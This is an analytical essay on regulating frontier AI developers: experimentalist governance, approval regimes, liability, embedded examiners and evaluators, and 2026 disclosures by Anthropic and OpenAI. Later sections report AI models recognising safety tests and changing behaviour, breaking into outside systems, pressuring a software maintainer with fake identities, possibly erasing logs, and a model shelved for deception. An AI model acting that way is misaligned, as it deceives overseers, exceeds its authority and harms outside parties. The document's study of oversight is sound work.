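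*The governance of financial regulation* (2010), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that senior policymakers kept destabilising policies in place even as they learned of the consequences, so the financial crisis did not primarily reflect a lack of power or information. If that is right, more expert staff would not have been enough to prevent it. Experimentalists could reply that their method requires policymakers to revise their goals, which was the missing step. But an AI agency could also see the evidence and leave its goals unchanged, particularly if the industry was doing well.

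### Who keeps public authority

Rena Steinzor of the University of Maryland made a more political objection. In *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen had proposed a "rolling-rule regime" for the environment, in which regulators keep revising standards in light of what local groups and firms achieve. They expected it to outperform both central commands and market-based methods. In *The Corruption of Civic Environmentalism*, Steinzor (2000) accepted that most supporters of such ideas were sincere, but accused them of ignoring the details of implementation and so making it easy for stronger political forces to take over the ideas for their own ends.

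In Steinzor's example, from April 2000, powerful members of Congress invoked civic environmentalism, the broader movement for local collaboration, to justify a bill that would have stopped the Environmental Protection Agency's latest effort to set pollution limits for rivers and lakes. Steinzor warned that public participation would be "window dressing for deals negotiated by industry and government" unless somebody committed the time and money to make it real. Steinzor had already concluded in 1998 that a set of milder reform proposals would probably degrade the environment, according to the editors' summary of Hausker (1999), in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation*.

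Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen had expressly denied that rolling rules meant the "abdication of public authority". Central authorities would still monitor performance, pool experience and enforce feasible standards. This is a fair answer to the charge that experimentalists want government to withdraw, but Steinzor objects that politicians can adopt the language of collaboration and leave out the enforcement. An AI accord that binds nobody is open to the same objection, even if its members meet often to share information.

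Sandra Eckert and Tanja Börzel edited a 2012 symposium on Sabel and Zeitlin's account of the European Union. In it, *Reflections on experimentalist governance* (Fossum, 2012) examined how experimentalism relates to hierarchical government. Critics often suspect that firms and member states cooperate only because a higher authority could impose a rule on them.

Sabel and Zeitlin, who replied to the symposium, distinguish a penalty default from ordinary hierarchy. In ordinary hierarchy, officials can write a workable rule themselves if negotiations fail. Officials who have only a penalty default may be unable to, so they still need the parties to find a solution.

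Fossum also argues that nobody can judge what experimentalism does for democracy without paying more attention to representation. Three developers and an agency could run an excellent peer review without anyone representing the people a model might harm. De Búrca and colleagues reply that opening decisions to new groups creates a forward-looking kind of accountability, though they admit it isn't traditional representative democracy.

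### When disclosure stops helping

Ford and Steinzor would expect a well-funded agency with real authority to do much better. Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute doubts that this will always be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines what happens as AI systems become more capable relative to the people overseeing them. It rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, the power to correct or halt a system (corrigibility), the ability of affected people to contest decisions (non-domination), whether authority sits at the right level, and resilience under stress.

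| Arrangement | Accountability | Power to correct or halt | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Strong | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | 6 |
| International nuclear inspections (as an analogy) | Strong | Strained | 2 |

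Rost found that the reasons for regulators' ignorance change as AI becomes more capable. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model protected by trade secrecy, and any trained reviewer with access could assess it. Frontier models are harder to assess because a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, can count centrifuges. Rost also cites evidence that models recognise safety tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour. Even a reviewer with full access to such a model's weights and training logs may not be able to tell how it will behave in use.

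This evidence supports both sides. If Alder's model behaves well only when it recognises a test, Alder may be as mistaken about the model as the regulator is, which is the shared ignorance that experimentalists describe. But the same behaviour would also weaken their remedy, because engineers from Birch and Cedar would be comparing test results that nobody can trust.

The ratings are weaker evidence. Rost devised the framework and made all 36 judgements alone, and offers the patterns as hypotheses. The arrangement for the most capable models is voluntary, so its poor ratings may reflect weak institutions rather than capable AI. Without that case, the counts on the capability scale are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which Rost says would not support even a hypothesis that strain rises with capability. Ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit the ratings about as well as ordering them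 by capability.

Rost's most useful finding for a regulator is that the power to correct an AI system seems to depend more on how institutions are designed than on understanding the system. An agency can order a shutdown without knowing how a model works. American medical regulators can approve in advance both a range of changes to an AI device and the conditions that trigger a new review. Rost suggests similar limits for frontier models, with someone outside the company policing them. But a model that can recognise a test could appear to stay within those limits.

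### The experimentalists' own conditions

De Búrca and colleagues supply some of the sceptics' best arguments. They suggest that in world politics, experimentalism works where governments can't write and enforce comprehensive rules but still agree on basic principles. It normally needs civil society groups to cooperate and a penalty default for parties reluctant to take part. They think it unlikely to thrive where there is substantial distributive conflict, penalty defaults are unavailable or ineffective, and unsatisfactory responses could do serious, irreversible harm. Because they list these problems together, one alone may not be enough to make experimentalism fail.

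Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about rules, since no government could write a comprehensive set that would last. It does much worse on distributive conflict, or conflict over who gains and who loses. Delaying Alder's model by six months sends customers to Birch, while the public bears much of the risk whichever company wins. Governments also disagree. Rost notes that Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's AI safety statement in February 2025, and that the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments.

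Whether a penalty default exists depends on the jurisdiction. The EU can fine developers, but in early 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute could neither compel a company to disclose anything nor block a release. De Búrca and colleagues point out that a consumer boycott, or one large country's control over its market, can have a similar effect to a legal threat. However, a boycott is of little use against a model that no consumer has seen.

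Some errors are also harder to undo than others. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't recall a model that thieves have copied. Whether experimentalist governance can supervise AI therefore depends heavily on how many of the dangers are irreversible. Civil society groups are poorly placed to help with any of these dangers. Rost reports complaints that the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose models favoured industry, and that civil society groups lack the data they would need to audit high-risk systems.

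The conditions therefore don't rule out experimentalism for a chatbot or a hiring program, but all three problems can occur together for frontier models used inside the companies. Governments can do most about the missing penalty default, because a legislature can create one even while companies and countries disagree about who should bear the risks.

### Approval before release, and liability

Many sceptics would rather make a developer prove that its model is safe before releasing it. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, the approach the US Food and Drug Administration takes to new medicines. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may release the model. Proposals in Congress have included this kind of licensing for AI.

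A regulator's power to refuse approval changes what firms do long before the regulator makes a decision. Firms run more tests because the regulator probably demands more evidence than they would demand of themselves. They also behave well in front of the regulator because they will need approval for their next product. And an official who remains unsure can say no, so developers no longer benefit from the regulator's ignorance.

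The official still has to judge the evidence, however, and Carpenter and Ezell show how much drug regulators already know. They can identify the molecule and the firm, and they know most of what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. They can also see that a trial is taking place. In one of the standard mathematical models of approval, the firm starts out knowing more about its product, but everyone can observe all the experiments, so Alder could not run four tests and report only one.

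Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Carpenter and Ezell say that the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread, and many organisations are involved in building and using a model. Approval before release would also miss a model that its developer uses only internally, unless the law covered that use. An agency needs to know less to run an approval system than to write detailed rules, but in some respects more than to run a peer review, because it must decide for itself when the evidence is good enough. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods and experiments with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of these problems. If so, approval and experimentalism may be less opposed than the sceptics suppose. Stigler's argument also implies that large developers might come to like an approval system that kept smaller rivals out.

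Officials need to know less in advance under liability. Suppose a $2 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes saves an expected $5 million by taking the precaution, so it will do so even if no official has heard of the precaution. But a company with only $200 million to lose saves an expected $1 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it won't. Even the richest developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Liability also gives developers a reason to look for unknown dangers, but no guidance on where to look.

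Courts also have information problems. They must connect the harm to a particular model, often using logs that the developer holds. If the law requires proof of negligence, they must also decide what a careful developer would have done. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued that American regulatory agencies grew partly because powerful firms had learned to subvert the courts. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts their work with Stigler's.

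Experimentalists could use liability as a penalty default, just as they could use the refusal of approval. A developer that hid a failed test from its reviewers could become liable for all the harm its model caused, though someone outside the company would still have to find out that the test took place.

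## The case for building independent expertise first

Governments have some control over how much they know about AI, because they decide how many experts to hire, what to pay them and what the law lets them see. Some people therefore want someone outside the AI companies to be able to check the companies' statements before a regulator relies on them. They agree with experimentalists that supervision has to be flexible because fixed rules would soon be out of date, but they share the sceptics' worry that a developer can mislead any regulator that has no other source of evidence.

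Suppose Alder reports that people reviewed 80% of its agents' risky actions within a day. Engineers from Birch and Cedar can ask Alder how it managed this, but someone with access to Alder's logs can check the figure by counting the reviews. Proposals differ on who should employ that person. A government could assign a permanent team of examiners to each developer, as it does with large banks. It could pay for a public laboratory that tests models, or license private firms to do the checking. It could also collect information and hire experts now while leaving most rules until later, which supporters call radical optionality.

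| Design | Who holds the information | Who pays | Who can compel access | Who can impose a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | The team assigned to the company | Usually the supervised companies, through fees | The supervisor | The supervisor |
| Public testing body, as in Britain | The testing body, if developers share it | Taxpayers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Licensed private regulators | The private regulator, which reports to the government | Developers, and perhaps investors or donors | The private regulator, as a condition of approval | The private regulator and, above it, the government |
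| Radical optionality | A government agency, with less sensitive facts made public | Taxpayers | The agency, for facts the law covers | For an unsafe model, nobody until lawmakers add rules |

### Examiners who stay with one company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and American bank examiners pay similar attention to the largest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Examiners don't always need to be based at the company, however. One American bank regulator tends to station its staff at banks permanently, while British regulators tend not to.

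Large banks send their examiners daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the examiners spend most of their time reading them. Examiners also meet managers regularly and ask how the managers became comfortable with a particular decision. At first they judge whether the bank has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks, much as under management-based regulation. If the answers seem inadequate, they can demand almost any document, question staff and sit in on internal meetings, so a bank can't prepare only for the questions it expects.

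In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for treating AI companies this way and for letting supervisors delay, change or reverse a model's deployment. Suppose Alder tells its examiners that a new model has failed every attempt at a dangerous task. The examiners could ask for the logs of every run, find that Alder tried four versions of the test, and repeat the test themselves at Alder's offices so that no copy of the model leaves the building.

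Supervision this close is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great harm and there are few firms to watch. Frontier AI probably meets both conditions. Supervising five developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 100 people. That is a small agency, but few people have the right skills.

The usual objection is that the examiners will come to side with the company. They spend years among its staff, may admire them, and can often earn far more by joining them. Because examiners promise to keep what they learn confidential, outsiders may not notice if the examiners become lenient. Wills lists several remedies, such as moving examiners to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised, and having other organisations review their work. But moving an examiner loses some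 of the knowledge of the company that justified a permanent team, and an AI researcher might refuse a government job that ruled out returning to industry for years.

Examiners also depend on the company to sort its records, because nobody could read them all, and managers can still make decisions in private conversations. Supporters reply that other kinds of regulation have these problems too, and that people with wide access are in the best position to notice gaps. Wide access gives them that advantage only if the regulator provides enough examiners, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission failed to do before the 2008 financial crisis.

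The financial crisis also showed that bank supervisors had studied each bank closely but neglected the dangers that banks created for one another. They then began to hold more "horizontal" examinations, which look at the same issue in several banks at once. Such examinations would give an experimentalist regime comparisons based on checked figures. But officials would make the comparisons, and Birch's engineers would never get to question Alder's. Cedar might not hear about a fault at Alder unless the examiners sent out a warning with the confidential details removed.

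Nuclear and bank supervisors also start with accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. Nobody has an equivalent for frontier AI. Examiners would have to work out what to measure as they went, and an experimentalist cycle could help because it includes revising the measures after each round.

### Public laboratories

Britain has gone furthest with public testing. Its AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gave no period for the spending. The institute has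 recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so skilled people do sometimes move from industry to government.

A public laboratory can therefore make up much of the shortfall in skill and computing power, but the institute still needs large budgets for individual tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's advice to read any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the computing budget used to produce it.

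The institute's funding doesn't give it a right to see anything, and it tests leading models before release because developers let it. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was only an appeal. The government was still considering how to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported.

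Critics say that a laboratory in this position has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Alder could send a new model only three days before release, lend a weaker version, or end the arrangement after a harsh report. Supporters can reply that developers benefit too, for example from early warning of weak safeguards and a good relationship with a respected laboratory. These benefits probably explain why developers have kept cooperating, but they give developers much less reason to cooperate when they expect a bad result, which is when the public most needs the test. Parliament could fix this by making access a legal duty, and the institute could otherwise carry on as before.

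Access before release would still not be enough. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* points out that some risks appear only once companies and public agencies are using a system, and that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment.

A public laboratory could greatly help an experimentalist regime by giving every developer's model the same test and computing budget. One developer could no longer look safer than another by choosing an easier test or defining failure more narrowly. But testing is only one part of the experimentalist cycle. The British institute does not agree goals with developers or make them justify their methods to one another, and no one is obliged to change anything after a bad result.

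### Private regulators under licence

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University doubts that governments can hire enough experts to regulate AI directly. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes regulatory markets instead, an idea developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
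2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods will achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer must hire one of them and meet its technical requirements.
4. The government monitors the private regulators and suspends or cancels the licence of any that fails.

Private regulators could be charities or businesses. They would charge developers fees and could raise money from donors or investors, so they could pay salaries that a government can't. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, describe a version in which licensed verifiers design and run the safety tests themselves. Alder could then no longer choose which results to report, as long as it gave the verifier the same model it was using.

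Developers would join a voluntary version of the scheme to gain legal protection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that met the standard could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as an internal system that escapes and defrauds people. That is sensible, but it means the legal protection has little to do with the internal systems that outsiders know least about. Hadfield and Freedman mention a more cautious bill in Ohio, under which a verified developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but an injured person could try to prove otherwise.

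Both schemes let developers choose and pay the people who check them. With five frontier developers and three private regulators, a regulator might have only two clients, and annoying one could cost it half its income. The corporate monitors Ford studied often came to see the company as a client even without competing for business. Developers might also look for the most lenient regulator, forcing the others to relax their standards to keep business.

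Hadfield replies that a private regulator has a reason not to be too lenient with its clients, because it loses all of them if the government cancels its licence. Ball would penalise the clients too. If the government cancels a certifier's licence because it overlooked violations, every developer it certified loses legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so developers have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. Officials may be unwilling to use it if most of the industry has chosen the same certifier, because they would expose several large companies to lawsuits at once. Hadfield wants enough competing regulators that developers could easily move to another, but a handful of developers may not provide enough work to support them.

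Either threat works only if the government can recognise a bad regulator. Hadfield argues that officials can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. This seems right for self-driving cars, where officials could compare accident rates with those of human drivers. Judging by results works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 1% among a careful regulator's clients and 2% among a lax regulator's. After five years, the careful regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one 90%. Officials would probably see two clean records and couldn't tell which regulator was better.

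Officials who relied on private regulators would have to examine those regulators' tests, and for that they would need some of the expertise they were trying to buy. Hadfield accepts that this approach depends entirely on the government's ability to oversee the private regulators. But officials could demand data from the regulators as a condition of their licences, and competing regulators would have a reason to report a rival that hid a risk. The closest American precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates brokers and can fine or expel them. A government agency has to approve its rules, but the authority has no competitors, so it provides little evidence about how competition between regulators would work.

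Regulatory markets are also experiments, but in methods of regulation. Several private regulators would try different ways of reaching the same outcome, and the government could learn from their results. Experimentalists would also want the regulators to share results with each other. A private regulator that invents a better test for deceptive models has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and may do so unless its licence requires it to explain the test to the others. On the other hand, Ball points out that developers risk breaking competition law if they exchange safety information directly, and that a private governance body could pass the information between them.

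### Information rights before rules

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should prepare to regulate AI before deciding how strictly to do so. It recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on being ready for it. The argument starts from the possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will do or which rules would help, but a technology with obvious military uses will eventually need some public oversight, and a competent agency takes years to build.

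They would first require developers to report sensitive facts to a secure government office and publish less sensitive ones. They would then add audits to check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. They would also protect employees who report serious dangers, even when no one has broken the law, and pay for more testing and better hiring. They note that the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have meant about five companies sending an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after the Trump administration revoked the order it was based on.

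Hadfield's proposal for a national register of frontier models would give a government similar information. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, its training data, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access, so the government could quickly stop sales by suspending the registration. A model that its developer never sells would be harder to control this way, because no customers would be checking the register.

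One objection is that an agency with new powers and staff will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties and testing laboratories are harder to abuse than emergency powers, which they deliberately leave out of their plan. They would also have elected politicians oversee the agencies. Hiring is a more practical problem because, they say, private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. They add that even Britain, which gives its institute roughly ten times as much as its American equivalent gets, spends far too little. They suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. It would be quick to assemble, but in an emergency at Alder, some of the best-informed members might be Alder's own employees.

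Experimentalists disagree for a more basic reason. They think regulators learn much of what they need to know by setting a provisional goal and seeing what happens. An agency could collect reports for five years and still not know which safeguards work if it never asked any company to try one. Winter and Bullock partly agree, since they want officials to get better at handling information by starting now. They also favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A government could use such a rule to begin an experimentalist cycle, for example by requiring peer review of internal safeguards once a developer's agents run without supervision for more than a week.

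The two approaches could therefore work together if the agency set a few provisional goals while building its staff. The difficulty is deciding how long to wait before adding real obligations. Winter and Bullock worry that early rules will be hard to remove, while a sceptic would worry that companies will use the delay to become too powerful to regulate.

### Supervising the company or the model

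The law has to define what inspectors may examine, whoever they are. Many proposals cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering the whole company instead. As an illustration, it suggests applying the law to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI.

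They point out that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In 2024 OpenAI released a small model, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used less computing power than the threshold in a prominent Californian bill of that year. Hundreds of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model. Other risks come from the company developing the model, such as careless protection of a valuable algorithm or an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

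The law could instead apply once a developer discovers that a model is dangerous, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look. If finding a dangerous ability brought Alder a year of inspections, its managers might quietly cancel the test. The test would not bring those extra inspections if the law already covered Alder because of its spending.

Company-level regulation would also make regular reporting easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that each developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. Nobody would then have to argue about whether an updated model counted as a new one. An experimentalist regulator could collect these reports from Alder, Birch and Cedar at the same time and compare them, but the proposal doesn't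 require any comparison. It would allow anything from simple disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants.

A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be easy to spot among so few developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies, but think the largest developers would still need special supervision. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out other research costs, but it suggests that a capable developer could stay well below $1 billion.

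## Do AI companies hide risks or fail to see them?

How much independent expertise a government needs depends partly on why it doesn't know about a danger. Inspectors may be able to find a danger that a company has kept quiet about, but the experimentalists' method of searching and comparing is more useful if the company has missed the danger too. Both happened in 2026. In several other cases, the company didn't know about the danger but could have found it with an ordinary check.

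### What Anthropic knew about its own speed

The best-documented case of private knowledge is the pace of Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

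The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

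Outsiders could hardly have measured the change from released products. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that hard to believe. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so some of the best-informed people outside Anthropic were wrong about something the company's own data showed. They did have a clue from about six weeks earlier, when Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside its model Opus 5.5.

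According to Brinsa, METR suggested that the public would have learned more from Anthropic's August risk report if it had described the speed-up from AI as roughly twofold instead of "not yet" twofold. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up and counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. In a stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

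The August wording was defensible, but a company whose threshold is two has a reason to describe a private estimate just below two as "not yet". Sceptics of flexible regulation need not assume any greater dishonesty than that. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

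Anthropic was also unsure how much of its own acceleration AI had caused, and its staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try far more ideas, and another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment, which matters a great deal for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

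Cotra tried to check the numbers against each other without secret data. AI models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. If models improve twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the researchers' output makes algorithms improve only √2 times as fast. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Since good ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, Cotra estimates that they would need to work about ten times as fast.

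In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that they voted with emoji on Slack, the company's messaging system, and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The result is strikingly close to the other estimate, but both numbers are rough, so the agreement shows only that they are compatible.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is reasonable if one fears a race, though it would justify withholding almost anything useful about AI research. It is less clear why Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, midway through the assessment and before METR had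 reached any conclusion. The company presumably knows how it divided the computing power, so the public's ignorance here is almost entirely due to information asymmetry.

### What evaluators may see and say

Anthropic has since widened METR's access, and six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the METR employees' publications. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

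Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

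| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits |
| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

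The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. METR's estimate for Anthropic relied on the scores of unreleased models, which METR could not have published under Transluce's terms. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors would know about a dangerous internal model even if the public did not. Transluce can also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A regulator could learn a good deal from a list of refusals, although a refusal doesn't prove that a company is hiding something.

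Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

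Slack messages matter because a finished safety report gives the company's conclusion but rarely records when somebody first worried about a problem. If an employee wrote in March that a monitor kept missing one kind of deception, and the company announced in September that it had just discovered the fault, the message would show that somebody already knew. Without such records, evaluators may be able to establish that a fault exists but not whether the company concealed it.

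OpenAI had no legal duty to invite anyone in. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Anthropic's more generous terms also depend on its consent. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

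### What the companies missed

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk for the worse. An inspector who had asked about gaps during those months would have received an honest but wrong answer.

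Sometimes a company has the facts but reasons badly from them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have rejected it based on the original report alone. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR published the review in May, and by November it reported that such acceleration was probably under way.

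The incidents that alarmed the public most happened during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

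Anthropic's account describes two separate failures. The first was an internet connection that an engineer could have found by checking the network before the test. Anyone planning such a test would list that hazard, so it is not uncertainty in the experimentalists' sense. The second was the models' behavior once they had evidence that their surroundings were real, which was harder to predict. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. Nobody yet knows how to write a checklist that would reliably prevent such recklessness.

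Disclosure dates reveal little about how long a company has known. Anthropic announced its four incidents over six weeks, which could mean it searched its old records and kept finding more, or that it held some back. Investigators would need to know when each incident happened, when an employee first noticed it and when the company told the people affected. Those people may also have evidence, because a model that enters another company's system can leave traces there.

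Outside testers found other problems. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said it found no evidence of real-world harm. At OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR says they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

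If a company's monitor is weak, the company will also miss some of what its agents do, which makes it harder to tell whether it is hiding a risk or hasn't seen it. The problem would be worse if agents learned to erase the evidence, and METR has warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. But if an agent did alter its logs, the company could hand over everything it had and still mislead a regulator.

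Outside tests can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the incident prompted Senate testimony and an investigation by METR. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outsiders often saw only a finished model, shortly before release.

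### A test that stopped a release

Companies sometimes act on problems that nobody outside could have discovered. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

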